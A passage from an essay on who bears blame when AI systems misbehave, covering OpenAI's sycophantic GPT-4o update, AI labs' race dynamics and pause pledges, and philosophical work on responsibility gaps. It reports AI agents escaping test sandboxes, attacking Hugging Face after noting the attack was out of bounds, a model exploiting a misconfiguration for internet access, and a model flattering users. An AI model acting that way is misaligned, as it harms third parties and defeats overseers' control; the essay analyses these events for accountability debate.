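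A developer that does all this can still unexpectedly build a misaligned system, and it will deserve little blame for that. Another developer may do none of it and build a system with the same flaw, which people will also call "misaligned".

### The flattering model that OpenAI released

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

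OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once, which reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves. For this update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and made changes involving the model's memory of its users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model further towards flattery.

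The automated tests before launch mostly looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour. OpenAI also has experienced staff try out each model by hand. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

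So OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, without announcing it in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call". It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence for them is people's impressions and the A/B results look good.

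By OpenAI's account, the company knew when it released the model that some testers were uneasy but had not worked out why, so this was not quite a known fault. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, gave a harsher version. As Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises it, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI says that users liked the model. The difference matters because a company can believe it is helping people by giving them what they like, whereas getting them to come back is good for business whether it helps them or not.

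Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the launch followed a series of moves that had worried safety experts, including a substantial cut in the time and resources for safety testing, which the Financial Times had reported earlier that month. The cut may not explain this failure, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and more time for its existing tests might not have revealed the problem.

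The updated model was misaligned, since it broke its developer's own rules, and OpenAI accepts that the failure was its own. To that extent the reply holds. But OpenAI failed twice, first by training a flawed model and then by releasing it. If it had listened to its testers and kept the model back, the model would have been just as misaligned, but it wouldn't have flattered anyone outside the company. So calling a model "misaligned" doesn't show whether its developer held it back or released it.

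Describing only the model makes it easy to overlook the decision to release it. OpenAI's first and much shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, explained that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found that post thin. He was delighted with the longer second post, which reminded him of a good engineering review after an outage, but he still called the episode "an AI personality bug". The phrase fits what went wrong in training but leaves out the decision to launch. The second post covered that decision because it also examined why the review had missed the problem and how the company had handled its testers' doubts, which an investigation of the model alone would not have reached.

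### A system that does what its owner wants

Suppose OpenAI had wanted a model that would keep people talking regardless of the harm. The same flattery would then have been what the company intended, so the model would have been aligned, even though the company would have behaved much worse.

A 2025 article in Psychiatric Times comes close to making this accusation. It claims that AI companies bring the flattery back after customers object that a more responsible chatbot is less friendly, and it attributes the companies' success partly to their "willingness to be evil". If companies do bring the flattery back on purpose, the chatbot is working as designed.

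The same difficulty arises when the owner's aim is political or military. In a column for The Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa discuss Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing, and has published a 22-point manifesto that discusses AI weapons and describes some cultures as "regressive and harmful". People can fear what a government might do with such software even if it works exactly as its maker and buyer want. Sharma and Monalisa ask who controls the companies and who can require one of them to pause, a concern that the word "misaligned" can't express.

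Defenders could widen the definition and measure a system against the interests of humanity, as some people already do. A system built to oppress people would then be misaligned even if it worked as its developer intended. But the reply starts from the claim that misalignment is the developer's failure, and this developer would have succeeded in making what it set out to make. One definition can't both cover a developer's bad aims and always indicate that the developer failed. It would be simpler to call such aims harmful.

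### Unsolved problems as excuses

Critics also reply that the definition matters less than how companies can use it. CNAS writes that reliably aligning AI with human intentions "remains an open scientific problem" and that it needs new discoveries more than engineering effort. A company's lawyer could use this to argue that the company isn't to blame for misalignment because nobody knows how to prevent it.

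A developer can be excused for not solving an unsolved problem, but not for running a system that depends on the solution in a place where failure will hurt other people. Similarly, a chemist who can't stabilise an explosive is still to blame if he stores it in a block of flats. CNAS doesn't treat the unsolved problem as an excuse either, and wants the law to require companies to report incidents, including those that involve unreleased models.

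That answers the lawyer, but the critics still have a point, because people who believe failures are inevitable may stop looking for ordinary ways to prevent them. Yudkowsky and Soares give a good example in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, though they use it to show how a profession can get used to needless risk. For more than two decades from the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients. Anaesthetists probably thought of each death as a tragedy that nobody could have foreseen. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards, and the death rate fell by a factor of a hundred. Better monitoring and isolation might also prevent many harms from misaligned AI, long before anyone solves alignment.

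Even fierce critics of AI companies can make the companies look like victims of their own machines. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, another page from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs induce psychosis "even as their developers try hard to get them to stop". They emphasise the developers' effort to show that the behaviour is hard to remove. OpenAI did withdraw its sycophantic update within days, but a reader of their sentence would not guess that the company had launched the update despite its testers' doubts.

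### Failures with nobody's name on them

Another objection is that people who blame "the developer" in general accuse no one in particular. OpenAI wrote "we decided to launch the model" but did not name who decided or who disagreed. Coxon accused two whole companies. Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which describes a motive but does not identify a decision.

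A company can also admit in general terms that its product is dangerous and still oppose any rule that would hold it responsible for the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a member of the New York State Assembly, who said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

The reply to this is that people can blame a company, officials can question it, and courts can order it to pay, all without knowing which manager made the decision. Naming individuals can even mislead, because it would be easier to name the OpenAI staff on call on 27 June, who advised that the run could continue, than to name whoever left such judgements to them.

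I think an accusation still has to identify a decision, even if it doesn't name anyone. A company can dispute, explain or apologise for "They launched the update on 24 April despite their testers' doubts". "They are gambling with our lives" may be true, but a company can agree with it without changing anything.

### Whether the company itself is misaligned

Some writers apply the idea of misalignment to the companies themselves. A second essay in Social Europe starts from Goodhart's law, which says that once people are rewarded for improving a measure, it tends to drift from what it was supposed to capture. Schools teach to the test, and companies sacrifice long-term aims to meet quarterly targets. The essay argues that AI agents pursue the rewards their developers set, while developers pursue the rewards that markets and governments offer, mostly for capability and speed. Companies may sincerely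 want safe AI and still drift from the public interest, just as an agent drifts from its developer's intentions.

The sycophantic update fits this well. The model learned from users' approval, which was a poor substitute for what was good for them. OpenAI then used another measure of users' approval, the A/B test, to decide whether to launch the model. The model and the company went wrong in the same direction for much the same reason. Volkswagen, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention as a company that gained from cutting corners, is an even closer match. It cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and engineers would call that reward hacking if a machine had done it.

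Volkswagen also shows a limit of the comparison. Few people would describe the company only as misaligned, because people at Volkswagen knew what the tests were for and could have refused to cheat. OpenAI's managers, too, had heard from their testers and could have given those doubts more weight than the numbers. The model had no comparable chance to reconsider what it was being trained to do. Describing a company only as a system that responds to incentives leaves out its managers, just as "the model escaped" leaves out the company.

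Calling a company misaligned also raises the question of whose intentions it should match. An AI model is judged against its developer's intentions, but the public never set an objective for OpenAI or Anthropic, and a company that puts profit before safety may be doing exactly what its investors want. To say that it is misaligned with the public is to claim that it ought to serve the public, and that political claim needs its own defence. Sharma and Monalisa make the claim directly when they point out that citizens can vote out a government but have little or no influence over an AI company's decisions.

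The Social Europe essay also warns that when thousands of interactions between agents combine to cause harm, it may be hard to tell whether the user, the deployer, the developer or the designer of the reward is responsible. That could well become a problem once many companies' agents interact. It was less of a problem in July because OpenAI filled all four roles.

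## Whether competition excuses a developer's decision to continue

When people call a model misaligned, the developer's decision to keep building AI is the easiest one to overlook. An engineer who investigates the model looks at its rewards, training and test environment. The decision to continue came before all of these, and every rival made it too, so it is easy to take for granted.

Companies defend the decision to continue by arguing that if they stop, a less careful rival will do the same thing, so stopping prevents nothing. This assumes that the rival would go ahead whatever the company did, that it would get there at about the same time, and that the result would be at least as bad. If the argument works, the developer had a good enough reason to take the risk and was not reckless.

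### A race between two companies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where each side does what is better for itself and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Whether the term fits depends on how much each lab would gain or lose by continuing or holding back, given what the others do.

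Suppose companies A and B must each choose to continue or pause. The market is worth 10 units. If they make the same choice, they get 5 each, and if only one continues, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Continuing also risks a disaster that could ruin either company. In the first column of payoffs, each company that continues adds a danger that lowers each company's payoff by 3. In the second, one company continuing creates the whole danger, which lowers each company's payoff by 6, and a second company adds nothing to it.

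| Choice | Each company adds danger | One company creates all the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |
| Only A continues | A 6, B −2 | A 3, B −5 |
| Only B continues | A −2, B 6 | A −5, B 3 |
| Both continue | A −1, B −1 | A −1, B −1 |

When each company adds danger, A does better by continuing, whether or not B pauses. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B pauses, and −1 instead of −2 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get −1, although each would have got 5 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the excuse is still false, because the danger falls by half if A pauses while B continues. A continues out of self-interest, since by pausing it would lose 4 units of the market and avoid only 3 units of danger.

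When one company creates all the danger, the excuse is true as long as B continues. But if B pauses, A also does better by pausing, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each company would stop if it could be sure that the other would. A company that wrongly assumes its rival will continue then creates the entire danger by itself. (If the whole danger cost each company less than 4, the profit from going alone would outweigh it, and A would continue even if B paused.)

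These payoffs cover only the two companies. Most of the people a disaster would hurt work for neither, so a choice can be better for A and much worse for everyone else.

In the table, the companies are also equally careful, but the excuse concerns a less careful rival. Suppose B alone would create a danger of 5, and A adds only 1. Stopping A would then prevent 1. If B copies A's safeguards and its danger falls to 4, the total is 5 with or without A, so stopping A prevents nothing. But if A's presence makes B hurry and raises B's danger to 6, the total is 7, and stopping A prevents 2. So a company that uses the excuse needs to know how its presence changes the danger its rivals create.

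### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions set out the safeguards each level of capability required and committed the company to pause if it lacked them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that commitment because of what the company calls a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

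The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge because of a forecast about its rivals.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: its tests often could not settle whether a model had reached a dangerous level, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The last is a good reason not to promise the safeguards. But a company that can't build them can still stop, and the old policy would have required Anthropic to do so. Only the argument about competitors is a reason to continue without them.

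Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. One is when it has a clear lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic will match them. It has made no such promise for a close race in which some competitor is careless. If every developer adopted the same terms and none had a clear lead or strong safeguards, none would have to stop.

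The policy does make the excuse easier to check. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers create anyway, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and a trust that helps govern it must also approve the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but he prefers breaking them openly to breaking them silently.

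### If someone else would have done it

The obvious objection is that an act doesn't become harmless because somebody else would have done the same. Suppose two factories each pour enough poison into a river to kill all the fish. Under the test applied earlier to OpenAI's decisions, neither factory caused the deaths, because the fish would still have died if either one had stopped. That can't be right, since nobody else poisoned the river. The test is unreliable when someone else would do the same harm, and the appeal to competition depends on that flaw.

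Competition also doesn't excuse particular harms. If OpenAI had kept its hacking tests closed in July, no rival would have broken into Hugging Face in its place.

A defender can answer that the excuse concerns the much larger danger of AI that nobody can control, not one break-in. It would matter little to the victims which company had built that AI. If a careless rival would certainly build it, a careful company that stopped would avoid blame but wouldn't save anyone.

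This is a serious answer, but it changes what the company has to show. Someone who offers an excuse admits to doing something wrong and asks for less blame. A company that says the world is safer with it in the race is claiming to do the right thing, so it has to be more careful than whoever would replace it. Not every company in a race can be more careful than its rivals, and Coxon thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

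### Asking for rules while continuing

Even a company that can't safely stop alone can ask governments to require every company to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 1 unit for continuing would make pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. Both would then get 5 instead of −1. A company that believes competition forces it to continue should therefore want the penalty to apply to every company, including itself.

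In June, OpenAI argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development the same month. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

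In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. It describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories and quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The statement doesn't call for a pause, so signing it required little of the companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

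Amodei's proposals in November would restrict developers more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he wants the law to require risk assessments before companies train advanced models and to let the government block unsafe ones. He also suggests requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted such a wait itself, but it lasts only 14 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The table would lead us to expect this gap, because a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too.

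The usual reply is that asking for rules may achieve nothing. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes Donald Trump, who in September ruled out "putting on brakes" while the United States leads China. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, a bill should have better prospects in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, but Trump can veto it. Others object to the rules themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that they would let the biggest companies shut out smaller ones. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down isn't enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

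A company that asks sincerely and fails may still be trapped. But asking doesn't make the systems it builds in the meantime any safer.

### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Each company believes its rivals won't stop partly because they haven't, and by continuing, it gives them the same reason to continue. In an assurance game, where each company would stop if it expected the other to, both can therefore be right that the other won't stop and still be responsible for the continued development.

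One company's conduct appears to change another's, for better and for worse. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 were affordable. But the Financial Times reportedly found that OpenAI had trained its models more aggressively to catch up with Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence encourages others to race too. Both effects are probably real, but nobody seems to have measured which is larger, and whether competition excuses a developer's decision to continue depends on the answer.

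Events in September also suggest that rivals' unwillingness to slow down could change. On the 12th, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face intrusion, which he thought every developer should treat as if it had happened to them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* records support from Elon Musk and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

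Their agreement after a summer of incidents doesn't show that they would have agreed in February. Agreeing to slow down is also easier than doing it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they released. Freedom Bunker reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing their most advanced models.

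### What the pauses cost

By then, both companies had already shown that they could stay in the race despite delays they did not choose. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined it.

OpenAI also stopped by choice. Condon counts two halts in three months, the first after the company disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The second followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

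Anthropic's delay is a better test of the excuse, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, and that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic did this without waiting for Google to stop. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading, though one morning's share price is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

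So continuing had been a choice, at least for weeks at a time. The pauses don't show that a company could stop for a year. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he put their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A short delay uses up only part of such a lead. Anthropic had also released two new models earlier in November, so it had new products to sell while it waited. Pausing may also have carried unusually little competitive risk in the second half of 2026. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had already noticed a lull among the leading companies in August, without any formal agreement.

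Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "infeasible and undesirable", but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping would be pointless even in that case if it prevented nothing. He also writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, which is close to what critics of the word "rogue" say.

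OpenAI could have avoided the July decision that mattered most just by keeping its hacking tests closed for longer. The September pause in training must have set it back more than that would have. During part of the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and the agents found unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The same exercise in early July might have found the flaw that agents later used to get to Hugging Face, and there is no evidence that a rival would have gained anything important in the meantime.

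## Whether an AI's agency reduces human responsibility

Besides competition, another reason for blaming a developer less is that the AI itself acted. In July, OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face as their target, divided up the work and carried on after some of them had written that the attack was out of bounds. Critics such as Khlaaf and Higgins reject this argument by denying that the models have any autonomy. They may not need to, because something can act towards a goal without being the kind of thing that can deserve blame, and even if the agents deserve some blame, OpenAI doesn't necessarily deserve less.

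### Acting towards a goal and deserving blame

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can apply physics, as with a falling stone. One can rely on its design, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Or one can treat it as having beliefs and goals and work out what it would sensibly do, which Dennett called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its circuits, but she can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Goedecke used much the same idea to defend human-like language as the better way to predict what AI agents will do.

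Moral agency, which makes someone a fit target of blame, requires more than pursuing a goal. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, sorts agents by what they can do. A robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency, because it pursues a goal and responds to its surroundings. A self-driving car also follows rules, under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its conduct and either defend or change that conduct. Neither the car nor a small child can do this.

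The July agents are harder to classify than the car. They wrote out reasons for and against the attack, and a few held back because of those reasons. If responsible agency depends only on what a system can do, they came closer to it than any system Nyholm discussed.

Philosophers disagree about what such behaviour amounts to. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* (2026) describes a sceptical camp, which holds that language models only simulate a mind at work, and another that is more willing to see them as agents. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, in the second camp, count a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. The July agents would probably qualify, but this kind of agency doesn't imply that they deserved blame.

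*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) limits moral agency to those who act intentionally, understand norms and can be accountable, and concludes that responsibility belongs to the people who design AI systems and delegate tasks to them. That conclusion partly follows from the definition. Another reason for it is that blame is largely meant to make someone feel guilt, apologise or make amends, and there is no good evidence that present models can do these things in more than words. A developer can retrain or delete a model, but it would do that to a faulty model whether or not the model deserved blame.

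Even a model that could feel guilt might have an excuse, because its developer would have shaped the aims it acted on. Some philosophers compare such a machine to a secretly manipulated person. If the comparison is right, the more the developer shaped the model, the less blame the model deserves. A critic can therefore accept that the agents planned, coordinated and knowingly broke rules, and still deny that they were to blame.

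### Whether blame is a fixed sum

If a future model did deserve blame for a harm, its developer would deserve less only if the total blame for each harm were fixed, so that more blame for one party meant less for the others. Everyday phrases such as "shifting the blame" suggest a fixed total, as does Hart's complaint that word choices can move responsibility from a company to its AI.

In 1985 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this picture of responsibility as a pie that people have to share. In his view, how responsible someone is for a harm depends on what she did, how freely she did it and what she could foresee. Other people can affect those facts, for instance by deceiving her, but their blame doesn't by itself reduce hers.

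The example of the two factories shows why he was right. Each pours enough poison into a river to kill all the fish. If blame were a fixed sum, each would be half as much to blame as a factory that did the same thing alone. With a hundred such factories, each would deserve almost no blame, even though each had knowingly poured in a lethal dose.

Neither OpenAI's decisions nor the agents' acts were enough on their own to cause the harm in July. In a simplified case, a company switches off a safeguard, and an AI agent then breaks into another firm and does $1 million of damage. The safeguard would have stopped the attack completely.

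| Safeguard | Agent | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Attacks | $1 million |
| On | Attacks | None |
| Off | Does not attack | None |
| On | Does not attack | None |

The damage would not have happened if the company had left the safeguard on, or if the agent had held back. The company's decision and the agent's act therefore each account for 100% of the difference, for a total of 200%. These figures don't have to add up to 100% because each compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. Similarly, a rectangle needs both width and height to have any area, so its area can't be divided into a share from each.

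Some philosophers who agree that blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided still think that someone is less responsible when her act was only part of what caused a harm. Zimmerman disagreed, because every act depends on other conditions to have its effect. But even if those philosophers are right, the AI's agency isn't what reduces the company's responsibility. A simple computer worm with no goals could happen to get through the same gap and do the same damage, after the company had made the same decision with the same knowledge. If a further cause makes the company less responsible, it does so by the same amount in both cases.

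Blame for an accident seems to depend on how far the harm was a normal result of what someone did. If a shopkeeper leaves petrol in an unlocked yard, most people will blame her less if an arsonist sets fire to it than if a customer drops a cigarette. A defender of the company could argue that this is because people treat the free acts of others as special. But people would also blame her less if lightning struck the petrol, and lightning isn't an agent. When an AI agent in a test of hacking skill tries a route it was not given, that is more like a customer dropping a cigarette than like a lightning strike. ExploitGym's developers had already seen this happen often. OpenAI would have a better excuse if an outsider had broken into its network and redirected the agents.

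Compensation is different because it is a fixed sum. A firm that lost $1 million should not collect $1 million from each of two parties, so someone has to divide the bill. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each party adds to the loss over every order in which the parties could be added. Switching off the safeguard adds nothing if it comes before the agent's act and $1 million if it comes after, for an average of $500,000. The same is true of the agent's act. But the agent has no money, so a person or a company will have to pay its half as well. Courts have their own rules for dividing compensation, some of which let a victim collect everything from one wrongdoer.

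None of this shows how people actually assign blame. Many may well treat it as a fixed sum, so that blaming the AI more means blaming the company less, and experiments could test whether they do. If they do, they are making a mistake, and critics can point that out without denying that AI systems are agents.

### The responsibility gap

An AI's agency could still reduce its developer's responsibility by making the harm impossible to foresee or control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known version of this argument, which goes roughly as follows:

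1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose what to do in light of them.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it learns, so its maker and its operator can't predict or control each thing it does.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for those things.
4. People can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
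5. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody can fairly answer.

Matthias argues that an operating manual transfers control of a machine from its maker to its user by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour.

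He thinks programmers lose control by degrees. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and correct every error. The designer of a neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI, can't read what the network has learned and has to infer it from tests. If the system keeps learning while in use, those test results soon go out of date, and the system has to make mistakes to improve. An agent may also act where its maker can't see it, so the maker may learn of a fault too late to step in.

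One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted this. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child.

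Matthias doesn't explain why the machine itself can't answer for the harm, but Robert Sparrow does in a similar argument about autonomous weapons. In Nyholm's summary, Sparrow holds that it makes no sense to hold a robot responsible when punishment can't make it suffer.

The argument's weak point is how much foresight it requires for responsibility. Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can know how often its lifts will go wrong, but rejects it because a statistic can't guarantee that no errors will occur. But people are often held responsible for risks they know only as statistics. Someone who drives through a village at twice the speed limit can't predict whether he will hit anyone, or whom, but he is still responsible if he does.

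In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. For an AI developer it is the main point, because the dispute is about decisions to train, test and release. How far the lack of a safer system excuses the developer depends on Matthias's claim that people can't do without learning machines. That claim is plausible for exploring planets or for diagnosing cancer in places with no specialist. But OpenAI could have tested the same models in the stricter sandbox that comes with ExploitGym.

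### Blame for an earlier decision

A drunk driver may have no control over his car when it crashes, but people still blame him because he had control when he chose to drink. A doctor who harms a patient because she doesn't know a drug is dangerous is to blame if she skipped the compulsory training on it. Philosophers call this tracing. It answers Matthias by looking for responsibility at a moment before the harm, when someone did have enough knowledge and control.

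Nyholm uses tracing when he imagines dangerous equipment that runs on a randomizing algorithm. The user can't predict what it will do, but if she knows it is dangerous and uses it anyway, she is responsible for the harm. Unpredictability alone therefore can't create a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that such gaps exist. They think a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They see control as the real problem, because people should build such machines to pose only a morally acceptable risk.

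OpenAI is easiest to blame for its decision to resume testing on 7 July. Agents had just taken over the same server, so the company should have expected another escape. It would have been harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would join an attack on another company. OpenAI is therefore more clearly to blame for letting its agents reach the internet than for the full scale of what they did there.

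Harm done by an AI can be traced to a human decision without anyone being to blame, because blame requires that somebody knew of the danger or should have known. OpenAI's training rewarded agents for going beyond their tasks, which the company noticed only after the incident. Whether it should have noticed sooner depends on what a careful developer would have checked at the time, and outsiders can't easily judge that. If a careful developer would have missed it too, the training helped cause the harm but isn't a reason to blame OpenAI.

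*Find the Gap* (2024) points out that people routinely lack full knowledge and control of what they do, even when no machine is involved. If that were enough to remove responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

### Harm that is nobody's fault

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises Daniel Tigard's argument that harms caused by AI leave no responsibility gap. In his view, if people can trace a harm to a human, they can hold that person responsible. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fit target of blame either, then it is a mistake to demand someone to blame, just as it would be after an earthquake.

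Harm caused by an AI differs from harm caused by an earthquake because a company built the AI, chose to run it and hoped to gain from it. Even if the company took every reasonable precaution, a victim can fairly expect it to explain what happened and help repair the damage. This expectation is compatible with Tigard's view in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), which describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technologies.

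*Find the Gap* accepts much of this but objects that Tigard doesn't explain what justifies the process. It borrows an answer from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think people are right to hold one another responsible partly because doing so makes them more responsible. On this view, criticising the developer is useful because a company that expects to answer for weak monitoring has a reason to improve it. Criticising a model has no similar effect unless its developer acts on the criticism.

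Peter Königs (2022) accepts that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps but argues that the gaps need not be a problem. *Tragic Choices* even argues that people should sometimes welcome them, because a machine can spare a person from having to make a terrible choice. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that Königs's position makes no sense, because a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved is like a calamity that doesn't bother anyone. The dispute is partly about what "gap" means. A gap may be harmless if the word means only that nobody deserves blame for a harm, especially when the victim receives compensation and the maker fixes the fault, but it is a problem by definition if the word implies that somebody ought to answer for the harm and nobody does.

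In 2022, Trystan Goetze argued that computing professionals are morally entangled with the systems they build, and so should take responsibility for what those systems do even when the professionals are not at fault. A familiar example of such entanglement is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own. People would think badly of him if he felt no worse than a bystander, and they would expect him to do more for the child's family than a bystander would.

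Anthropic did something like this when it treated the repairs after its own incidents as its job alone. That deserves some credit, but it can also take the place of admitting fault, because accepting responsibility in general terms is easier than saying it should have checked the internet connection. Entanglement is a good reason for a blameless developer to help, but it doesn't excuse a careless one from addressing what it did wrong.

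### Agents under supervision

Nyholm also disputes the idea that machines act on their own. He imagines an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary, so the adult is responsible. Nyholm thinks people usually work with machines in a similar way. A self-driving car does most of the driving, but people choose the destination, set the rules and can take over.

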